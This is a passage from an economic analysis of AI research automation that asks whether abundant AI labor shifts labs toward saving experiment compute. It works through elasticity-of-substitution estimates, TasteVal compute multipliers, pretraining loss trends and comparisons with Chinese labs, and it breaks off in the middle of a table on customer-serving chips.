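Davidson points out that economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two. Applying such an estimate to a hundredfold or thousandfold increase assumes that σ stays constant throughout. This objection applies to both his own range and the manufacturing estimate.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover much larger changes, but over the decade they studied, compute became abundant relative to researchers, which is the opposite of AI labor becoming abundant relative to compute. The data show that a lab can use much more compute per researcher, but not whether it can use many more researchers with the same amount of compute.

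*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment in place of data, which is lacking. It describes a lab with the same compute as a normal one but a fifth as many employees. They work 50 times more slowly, and the best of them are less talented. Most people would expect this lab to make much less progress. By the same reasoning, a lab with far more and far faster researchers than today's should make much more.

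The CES function shows where this reasoning can fail. If we ignore talent and treat the slow lab as having 250 times less labor, then at σ = 0.5 with equal weights, its research effort falls 125-fold, whereas 250 times more labor would only double research effort. Labs choose their mix of people and chips, and one that spends its money well will not hire far more people than its chips can support, so it would not be a strange coincidence if today's labs were right at the point where more labor stops helping. The thought experiment makes a very low σ less plausible but does not rule it out.

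How soon the ratio of AI labor to compute leaves its past range depends on how labs divide their chips between running AI agents and other work. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. At those rates, AI labor per unit of compute would take about eight years to rise a hundredfold if labs kept dividing their chips in the same way. But labs are changing that division, as the jump in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coders shows.

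### More researchers or better ones

Estimates from other industries also don't measure what happens when workers become more capable, since they mostly compare more workers with fewer. Davidson thinks they therefore make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times.

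This doesn't necessarily mean a higher σ. Better researchers may write code faster, which raises labor efficiency, or choose more informative experiments, which raises experiment efficiency. The second gain eases the shortage of compute even if labor and compute are strong complements. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that there is hardly any data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers. They note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably contribute little.

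Adding researchers can also be of little use for reasons unrelated to compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may do the same work, and the second copy of a discovery is mostly worthless. If a lab doubled its AI researchers and saw little improvement, it could easily mistake such duplication for a low σ.

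The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates these effects. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a lab completes. Research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results) multiplies the value of those experiments. Coding labor has diminishing returns of its own, so a hundredfold increase counts as only about a tenfold one.

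The AI Futures Project model's central value for ρ is −0.155, which implies a σ of about 0.87 between compute and coding labor after that discount. Its 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times. If the two inputs had equal weight, these limits would correspond to σ values of 0.5 and 0.88. The project says that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses, and the wide range suggests it has little confidence in this one.

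People who work at the labs are also unsure how far extra labor would speed up progress. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a lab that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies who think 30 times as fast. They expected experiments to become a bottleneck and guessed that this 900-fold increase in labor would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

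If progress is proportional to research effort and the two inputs have equal weight, these guesses imply a σ between 0.5 and 0.93. But Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending that compute's weight is about two thirds, which would put σ between 0.64 and 1.16. A guess of 20 could therefore imply that the inputs are either complements or substitutes, depending on compute's weight.

### Measurements that could narrow the range

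No lab has published a better measurement in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Recent models of AI progress therefore assume an answer or avoid the question. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute, partly for simplicity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives labor and compute separate rates of diminishing returns. Tadepalli (October 2026) notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labor, but leaves the question to future work.

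The most direct way to estimate the elasticity would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed randomizing compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing labor too, and using AI labor instead of people to make the experiment cheaper.

Another proposed method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. In the CES model, the three answers show whether the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above or below one. If doubling both inputs speeds up progress by more than the two separate gains multiplied together, the inputs are complements and σ is below one. For example, if doubling either input alone makes progress 1.3 times as fast and doubling both makes it twice as fast, σ is below one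 because 2 is greater than 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69.

Such answers would have to be very precise. The table shows how much research effort rises when a lab adds researchers but keeps its compute fixed, starting from equal weights on the two inputs.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.89 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

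Managers can't tell a gain of 40% from one of 47%, so questions about doubling could detect only an extreme elasticity. An experiment with ten or a hundred times the AI labor would be much more informative, and it would measure σ at the ratios of AI labor to compute that labs are moving toward. Such an experiment is practical because a lab can run a hundred times as many AI researchers for a week, although it can't hire a hundred times as many people.

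### What each estimate implies for the direction of research

The last table shows the factor by which relative returns change under each estimate when AI labor increases a hundredfold and experiment compute and both efficiencies stay the same. In the basic model, this factor is $100^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$.

| Basis of the estimate | σ | Relative return to amplifying AI labor is multiplied by | Research shifts toward |
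|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 17 | amplifying AI labor |
| The same, with a rough correction for algorithms in both price and quantity | about 1.5 | 4.6 | amplifying AI labor |
| Whitfill and Wu, with algorithms in the price only | 0.89 | 0.57 | saving compute, slightly |
| AI Futures Project, central value | 0.87 | 0.5 | saving compute, slightly |
| Davidson's range | 0.83 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | saving compute slightly, or neither |
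| Manufacturing | 0.7 | 0.14 | saving compute |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | almost 0 | saving compute, almost entirely |

The AI Futures Project's factor would be 0.7 instead of 0.5 with its discount for adding many coders at once.

The two extreme rows deserve little weight because they depend most on the assumption that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute. People who have thought about the question in detail mostly put the elasticity a little below one. Their judgments are not independent of each other, and none is a measurement, but they at least concern AI research rather than factories. If they are right, a hundredfold increase in AI labor would roughly halve the relative return to amplifying it. That effect could easily matter less than how hard each kind of improvement is to find.

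If σ stayed the same, a second hundredfold increase would multiply the relative return by the same factor again. With σ at 0.89, the relative return would then be about a third of its original level, and it would be lower if σ fell during these increases.

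## Which research methods save compute, which amplify AI labor, and which do both

If the elasticity σ is a little below one, a lab with plentiful AI labor should lean slightly toward research that saves compute. To do so, the lab needs to know which of its projects save experiment compute and which amplify AI labor, though many do both. The savings that AI companies announce are often in the compute used to train finished models rather than the compute used to test ideas.

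### Methods that raise one efficiency

Experiment efficiency, $A_C$, rises when a lab can answer a question without running a full-scale test. It can train a small model instead of a large one, stop a run that is going badly, or fit a curve to several small runs and extrapolate to a large one.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used small models to compare how much better data and better model recipes had contributed to progress from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. No run used more than $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute, or about seven hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. In these runs, better data cut the compute needed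 for a given test score 12-fold over the six years, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

Small models can also mislead, because some methods only work well at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a new architecture that is 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Extrapolating from several sizes helps if the advantage already grows visibly among the small runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs can forecast how strong a model will be from its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training.

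Labor efficiency, $A_L$, rises when the same chips do more research work. The simplest way to raise it is to make the AI researchers cheaper to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, a test of AI systems as researchers, by slightly changing their software to reuse more of the text a model had already processed. This cut the cost of running the AI researchers about fivefold without changing their results.

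Better coordination can have a similar effect. *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett 2026) describes a paper in which a cheap model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, ran in a loop of managers and workers. Its score on 100 hard programming problems rose from 84.2 to 93.0. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4 in a single call, at more than ten times the cost. Programming problems need almost no experiment compute, so the gain is only in labor efficiency. A research project may be harder to divide among agents.

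Automated AI researchers can also become able to work alone for longer. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

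In Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains increase the supply of automated research labor. Capability gains let AI systems take over more tasks but add no labor, so the lab has to spread the same compute over more of the work.

### Improvements that raise both

More efficient architectures both save compute in experiments and amplify AI labor. In a standard language model, each token (word piece) attends to all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of compute when the text is long. The model in DeepSeek's paper *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) attends to only a selection of them. On texts of 64,000 tokens, attention ran six to nine times as fast in training, and DeepSeek expected it to run more than eleven times as fast when the model writes. This reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers that read long files and logs, and to run experiments that train models on long texts.

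A shared improvement makes both inputs more efficient, so a lab doesn't have to choose which one to improve. If both become 10% more efficient, research effort rises by 10% regardless of σ and the input shares, because the shares add up to one. If experiments have a 60% share, an improvement to experiments alone must be nearly 17% to be worth as much. A lab should therefore choose the shared improvement unless the single-input improvement is much easier to find. The price effect and the market-size effect can redirect less research when more of the available improvements are shared.

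However, few shared improvements help both inputs equally. Suppose a better training algorithm reaches a given capability with a quarter of the compute. Under the usual scaling rule, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute, so the lab can match its old model with one half the size. This favors experiments, because an experiment that trains a model to that capability now needs a quarter of the compute it did before, while running an AI researcher of that capability needs half.

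The lab could also use a better algorithm to train a better model with the same compute, in which case the gain goes mostly to AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute. If the lab needs experiments close in size to its best models, those experiments use as much compute as before. So whether a better algorithm saves experiment compute depends partly on how the lab uses it.

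### More thought or better experiments

A lab may get more from each hour of experiments simply because its researchers think more about each one. Economists call this substitution, since the lab uses more of one input and less of the other while its methods stay the same. A new method that makes every experiment more informative for the same amount of thought is technical change, and it raises $A_C$.

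The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose σ is 0.5, the inputs have equal weight and all quantities start at 1. With ten times as much AI labor, the lab can do the same research with 1/1.9 of its experiment compute. Doubling $A_C$ instead would halve the compute it needs, so an outsider would see almost the same saving. But another tenfold increase in AI labor would raise the saving only from 1.9-fold to 1.99-fold, while a second doubling of $A_C$ would raise it to fourfold.

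This matters for the theory because a lab can start substituting as soon as it has more AI labor, without improving anything. An observer who mistook substitution for technical change would conclude that the lab had already turned its research toward saving compute, and would expect the savings to continue, although at a low σ they would soon run out.

### TasteVal

TasteVal measures how much experiment compute an AI researcher needs. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning existing models. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. This agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill have little effect on the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and last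 up to 120 hours. The researcher's own thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours.

For comparison, 24 human experts used the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt sets the standard. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

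Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the best models at each date, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

Progress in the final results did not speed up in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured each attempt's improvement over a naive solution, relative to the expert's improvement. This ratio doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Opus 5.5 ended only 14% ahead of the experts. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner but don't get much further in the time available.

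The table gives the multipliers that help most in telling substitution from technical change.

| AI researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Opus 5.0, medium effort | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 |
| Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |
| Opus 5.0, maximum effort and forced to keep thinking | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 |
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
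| Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

The first four rows look like substitution, because the same model needs less experiment compute when it thinks more. In the fourth row, the software kept Opus 5.0 from going idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. It canceled 3.4 experiments per attempt, compared with 1.25 at ordinary maximum effort. So the extra thinking saved compute partly by leading the model to stop experiments early, which is a well-known method.

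At the scale of these tasks, this substitution cost more than it saved. On the six tasks Jaffe and Sherburn compared, Opus 5.0 with forced thinking was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as it was at ordinary maximum effort, but the total cost was 53% higher. Based on their average costs, each attempt cost roughly $140 more and saved about 11 hours of chip time, worth $28 at their price of $2.50 an hour. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so forced thinking may not have saved any compute.

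If the same thought saved 11 hours on a thousand chips, it would save $28,000, so the relative price of thought and experiments depends on the size of the experiments. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for the chip, so AI labor was the larger cost. In a lab that tests ideas on thousands of chips, the experiments would probably cost far more than the AI labor.

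The last two rows fit technical change better than substitution. At the maximum setting, the multiplier rose from 0.84 for Opus 4.8 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 may think more at that setting, so comparing the models at the same setting doesn't rule out substitution. But Opus 5.0 reached a statistically indistinguishable multiplier only with forced thinking, at a total cost 42% higher than Opus 5.5's. This suggests that Opus 5.5 chose better experiments.

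Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the submitted solutions by originality, and none contained a component missing from the literature. The human experts submitted nothing that original either. The stronger models seem to have been better at choosing and combining known techniques.

Jaffe and Sherburn treat this skill as a multiplier on compute, as does *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research judgment, so the skill belongs in $A_C$. But Jaffe and Sherburn also suggest that it may have improved as a byproduct of general progress in the models. If so, a lab that trained a better model to amplify its AI labor would have raised its experiment efficiency unintentionally. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI researchers need less experiment compute than they used to, but weak evidence that any lab directed its research toward saving compute.

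Higher multipliers would make pure substitution easier to rule out. Suppose experiment compute accounts for half the value of research done at the experts' level. If σ is 0.5, more or better thought with an unchanged $A_C$ can never save more than half the compute, so the multiplier cannot exceed 2. If σ is 0.9, the limit is 512. The interval for Opus 5.5 includes 2, but six more months on the recent trend would bring the multiplier to about 9, which thought alone could not explain if σ is 0.5.

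In another part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn tested more directly whether thought can replace experiments, since a model that can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation in training would allow. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This progress is steady but much slower than the recent rise in the compute multiplier, so better prediction of scores probably explains only part of that rise.

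All of these tasks are small and come with a quick, reliable score, which most frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts Opus competed against still had the scores. The multiplier also measures time on one chip. An AI researcher that learns from a sequence of experiments in half the time might not be able to do the same work on half as many chips at once.

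### Pretraining progress in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any further training. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

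This could mean that abundant AI labor has begun to speed up pretraining research. gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated human work all at once, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. The dates fit this explanation well.

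The jump may also be partly an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, that OpenAI admits the test sample is small, and that the results may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. The blog's author doubts that an artifact explains the curve.

Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show that research has turned toward saving experiment compute. A better pretraining method is usually a shared improvement, and a larger training run doesn't improve the method. The earlier years are better evidence of the direction of research. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on OpenAI's pretraining measure as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages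 of training and from models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. This kind of training mainly produces better AI workers, which raises labor efficiency.

The same is true outside OpenAI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose about half as fast (interval 35% to 75%) as at the open-weight frontier. A large part of recent progress therefore doesn't appear in pretraining loss.

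Anthropic published its loss data in December 2026. Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in training. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

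At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of peak speed, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $170 million. By Josh You's figures, Anthropic's whole bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company clearly trains its models efficiently, but single training runs seem to be a small part of its budget.

A research method can save training compute without saving experiment compute. A lab can use a lot of compute on thousands of experiments to find a recipe that reduces the compute needed for its final training run. A recipe that works best at large scale may also save little compute in the small runs on which the lab tests most of its ideas. In Davidson's made-up example, an architecture reduces the compute needed for the large run by 75% but for the small run by only 9%.

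Davidson recommends measuring algorithmic progress with training compute held fixed. In his illustration, a company estimates a threefold gain in efficiency because it trained its new model with more compute than the old one, but the gain is 2.5-fold when it compares the two sets of algorithms at the old amount of compute. To measure experiment efficiency, a lab would have to compare algorithms at the size of a typical experiment. Patel and Han's results, at a scale where a run takes hours, are closer to this. Spread evenly over the six years, they amount to gains of about 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.2-fold a year from model recipes.

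The best evidence on the direction of automated AI research is inside the labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Labs with few chips

Comparing labs could test the theory without a forecast. If σ is below one, a lab with less experiment compute per researcher should put more of its effort into saving that compute. In the basic model with σ = 0.5, a lab with a tenth as much compute per researcher as another would end up with experiments about 3.2 times as efficient, relative to labor, as the other lab's. At σ = 0.9, the ratio would be only 1.26. At σ = 2, the lab with less compute per researcher would instead focus on making its researchers more productive.

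Chinese labs are the natural comparison, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. The prediction is clearest while people still do much of the research, because a shortage of chips doesn't reduce the number of people. Once AI systems do the research, a shortage of chips reduces both compute and labor. A lab that can move its chips freely between the two then has no reason to favor one kind of efficiency over the other.

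DeepSeek is the best-known case. According to its December 2024 technical report, the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 with slower links between chips to comply with the export controls, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote communication software to make better use of those links, which looks like a direct response to scarcity. But the cost excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so we can't tell from it whether the company needed fewer experiments than its American competitors. DeepSeek also uses sparse attention, which reduces the compute needed to train and run its models. Any lab short of chips would want that, whatever its elasticity.

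Compute-rich labs save training compute too, as the Claude models show. As Salter objected to Hicks, a company gains from any large reduction in cost, whether or not the input it saves is scarce. So an efficient model from a Chinese lab is weak evidence that scarcity changed the direction of research. It would be better evidence if Chinese labs saved more experiment compute, relative to their other improvements, than American labs do.

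The few Chinese models in TasteVal show no sign of having been trained to be especially economical with experiments. If they had been, their compute multipliers should have been higher than those of American models with similar final results. GLM 5.3, from Z.ai, had a multiplier of 0.59, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about equal final results. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, had a multiplier of 0.45 with about the same final results. The intervals are wide, though, and TasteVal measures the judgment of the models a lab produces. The lab's own researchers may use compute-saving methods that never become part of a model.

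Budgets give a little more support to the theory. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, compute made up a larger share of combined spending on compute and staff at MiniMax and Z.ai than at Anthropic. A σ below one would produce this difference if compute is more expensive relative to pay in China, as it probably is. But Anthropic's share is a lower bound, so the true difference could be small or zero.

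The two Chinese companies also put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs than OpenAI did in 2024. This left a smaller share for experiments, which is what we would expect if they had learned to get more from each experiment. They may also have needed fewer experiments because other labs had already done the compute-intensive exploration. A company that follows published methods, or trains on the output of stronger models, can skip many experiments without having a better way to run them. Chinese labs also publish more of their methods than the leading American labs do, so compute-saving work in China is easier to see.

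## What each improvement costs to find, and what customers pay for

The price effect and the market-size effect determine what an improvement is worth to a lab, but not what it costs to find. Suppose a research budget buys the same percentage gain in either AI labor or experiments, and the two gains are equally valuable. AI labor then increases a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.9, amplifying labor is still the better choice if the budget now buys a gain in labor more than 1.7 times as large as the gain in experiments. If σ is 0.5, the gain in labor must be more than a hundred times as large. When σ is a little below one, a modest difference in cost could therefore matter more than a hundredfold increase in AI labor.

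### How past progress changes the cost

In his 2002 model, Acemoglu lets past progress affect the cost of further progress. For a lab, his research functions become

$$\dot A_L = \eta_L\, A_L^{\frac{1+\delta}{2}} A_C^{\frac{1-\delta}{2}} R_L \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot A_C = \eta_C\, A_C^{\frac{1+\delta}{2}} A_L^{\frac{1-\delta}{2}} R_C$$

Here $\dot A_L$ is how fast labor efficiency rises, $R_L$ is the amount of research aimed at raising it, and $\eta_L$ is how productive that research is to begin with. The terms for experiments are defined the same way. State dependence, δ, ranges from zero to one. At δ = 0, progress on either input helps research on both equally. At δ = 1, research on each input builds only on past progress on that input.

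Suppose labor efficiency has grown to four times experiment efficiency, and $\eta_L$ and $\eta_C$ are equal. A unit of research then adds as much to labor efficiency as it would to experiment efficiency if δ = 0, and four times as much if δ = 1. In percentage terms, the gain in labor efficiency is a quarter of the gain in experiment efficiency if δ = 0, and equal to it if δ = 1.

The lab divides its research so that the last unit earns the same on both inputs. With the relative reward from the basic model, the long-run ratio of efficiencies is

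$$\frac{A_L}{A_C} = \text{constant} \times \left(\frac{\eta_L}{\eta_C}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\delta\sigma}} \left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{1-\delta\sigma}}$$

The table shows how a hundredfold increase in AI labor per unit of compute changes this ratio.

| σ | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/10 | 1/22 | 1/100 |
| 0.9 | 1/1.6 | 1/2.3 | 1/100 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 10,000 | all research goes to one input |
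| 2 | 100 | all research goes to one input | all research goes to one input |

State dependence makes the response larger, and if it is strong enough, $A_L/A_C$ has no stable value. When $A_L/A_C$ rises by 1%, the relative reward for another labor improvement falls by 1/σ percent, but research on labor becomes δ percent more productive relative to research on experiments. If σ is below 1/δ, the fall in the reward is larger, and the lab eventually returns to improving both inputs. If σ is above 1/δ, each improvement makes the next one on the same input more attractive, so all research goes to one input, and which one depends partly on the starting point. A lab that already had very good experimental methods might keep improving only those, even after AI labor became abundant.

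At δ = 1, a unit of research always raises an input's efficiency by the same percentage, so the lab works on whichever input has the higher research productivity multiplied by share. Suppose σ is 0.5, research is equally productive on both inputs, and each input accounts for 50% of the value of research. A hundredfold increase in AI labor cuts labor's share to 1%, so the lab works only on experiments. Each gain in experiment efficiency raises labor's share, and the shares are equal again once experiments are a hundred times as efficient. After that, the lab improves both inputs at the same rate. If research on labor were twice as productive as research on experiments, the lab would stop working only on experiments earlier, when their share had fallen to two thirds and labor's had risen to one third.

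At σ = 2, the same increase in AI labor raises labor's share from 50% to 91%. The lab then improves its AI researchers, which raises their share further, and it never returns to improving experiments.

### How strong state dependence is in AI research

δ is unlikely to be close to one in AI research, because later gains are probably harder to find than earlier ones. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

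Acemoglu uses simpler research functions for the case where ideas get harder to find. Labor efficiency follows $\dot A_L = \eta_L A_L^{\varphi} R_L$, and experiment efficiency follows an equation of the same form. If φ is below one, each percentage gain takes more research than the last. The long-run ratio of efficiencies has the same formula as before, with φ in place of δ.

Under these functions, if doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency r times, then φ = 1 − 1/r, so we can use estimates of r to roughly estimate φ. Tadepalli puts r at 1.07 for AI models and collects estimates for several fields. The table gives the φ that each implies.

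| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (r) | Implied φ | All research goes to one input if σ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | −0.20 | no limit |
| AI models, Tadepalli's central estimate | 1.07 | 0.07 | 15 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.17 | 6 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

Tadepalli's 95% interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52, which puts φ between −1.2 and 0.6. If φ were 0.6, all research would go to one input whenever σ was above about 1.7. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ for raw compute, 2.58, is above that limit, but the estimates near or below one are not. If σ is 0.9, a hundredfold increase in AI labor would raise the ratio of experiment efficiency to labor efficiency by a factor of 1.6 with Tadepalli's central estimate of r, and by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.7 over his interval.

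These calculations assume that φ is the same for both inputs and that progress on one does not improve the other. The second assumption is doubtful because some improvements, such as better architectures, are shared. But the calculations would have to be very inaccurate for abundant AI labor to push all research toward one input.

### Which improvement is easier to find

Many improvements to AI labor are cheap to test, because the lab can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their results and costs. For example, testing the software change that made TasteVal's AI researchers cheaper to run didn't require training a model.

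Improvements to experiments can be more expensive to confirm. A lab can check a method for predicting large training runs from small ones only by doing some large runs. Research on saving compute may therefore need a lot of experiment compute itself, so a shortage of experiment compute would raise the cost of the research that could relieve it.

Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model architectures with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the size of frontier models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Small tests alone could therefore have missed most of the gain.

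The difference in testing costs may be smaller than it looks. A lab trains large models for its customers anyway, and each of these runs also tests the predictions from small runs. A method that passes can then save compute in thousands of later experiments. Better AI researchers can also be expensive to test, because some improvements require training a new model. A benchmark then shows whether the model can finish a programming task, but not whether its research ideas are good.

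A lab can also increase labor efficiency without a new idea, by training a small model for much longer than usual or on the outputs of a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. This becomes more attractive as the lab runs more AI researchers, since it only has to do the training once. More training compute can also make models more capable. In Tadepalli's central figures, better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and more training compute accounts for the rest. But the extra training needs chips that the lab could have used for experiments.

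If one kind of improvement were much easier to find, we might expect it to have progressed faster. The table shows the rates Tadepalli compares, converted to yearly gains.

| What became more efficient | Period | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, not counting better hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
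| Pretraining language models to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | not reported |

Tadepalli concludes that progress has been about equally fast in running models and in training them. The central estimates are close, but the intervals are so wide that one rate could easily be twice the other. The estimate for running models comes from a small set of open-weight models over less than two years.

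Prices give a much less reliable comparison. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. These figures include better hardware, changes in what companies charge, and savings from using extra compute in training. Comparing them with the 2.7-fold gain in pretraining would lead someone to greatly overestimate how much easier it is to amplify AI labor.

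Training efficiency is also only a rough guide to experiment efficiency, and the more direct evidence is mixed. If most experiments are small, they may have benefited mainly from gains that don't depend on scale, which were only about 9% a year. But the efficiency of Patel and Han's small models rose about 1.5-fold a year from better data alone. TasteVal's compute multiplier has recently risen at a rate of 16-fold a year, although part of that may be substitution.

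Even with accurate rates of progress, outsiders couldn't tell which improvement takes less research to find, because they don't know how labs divide their research. If labs put ten times as much research into running models as into designing experiments, for example, similar rates would mean that improvements to experiments were much easier to find. The best argument for a difference is that labor improvements are often easier to test, but the measured rates neither confirm nor rule out a difference large enough to matter at σ = 0.9.

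### Customers enlarge the market for better AI labor

A lab also sells AI labor. The model that works as an AI researcher can write software for paying customers, but nobody outside the lab buys its experiments. A cheaper way to run models therefore lowers the lab's costs for every customer as well as every AI researcher. Customers' work also doesn't have to wait for experiments, so it isn't subject to the price effect that can make one more AI researcher nearly worthless.

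Suppose a lab has 1,000 research chips. It uses 900 for experiments, because experiments are scarce and valuable, and 100 to run AI researchers. The table shows how many chips a 1% gain would free as the number of chips serving customers grows.

| Chips serving customers | Freed by running models 1% more efficiently | Freed by running experiments 1% more efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
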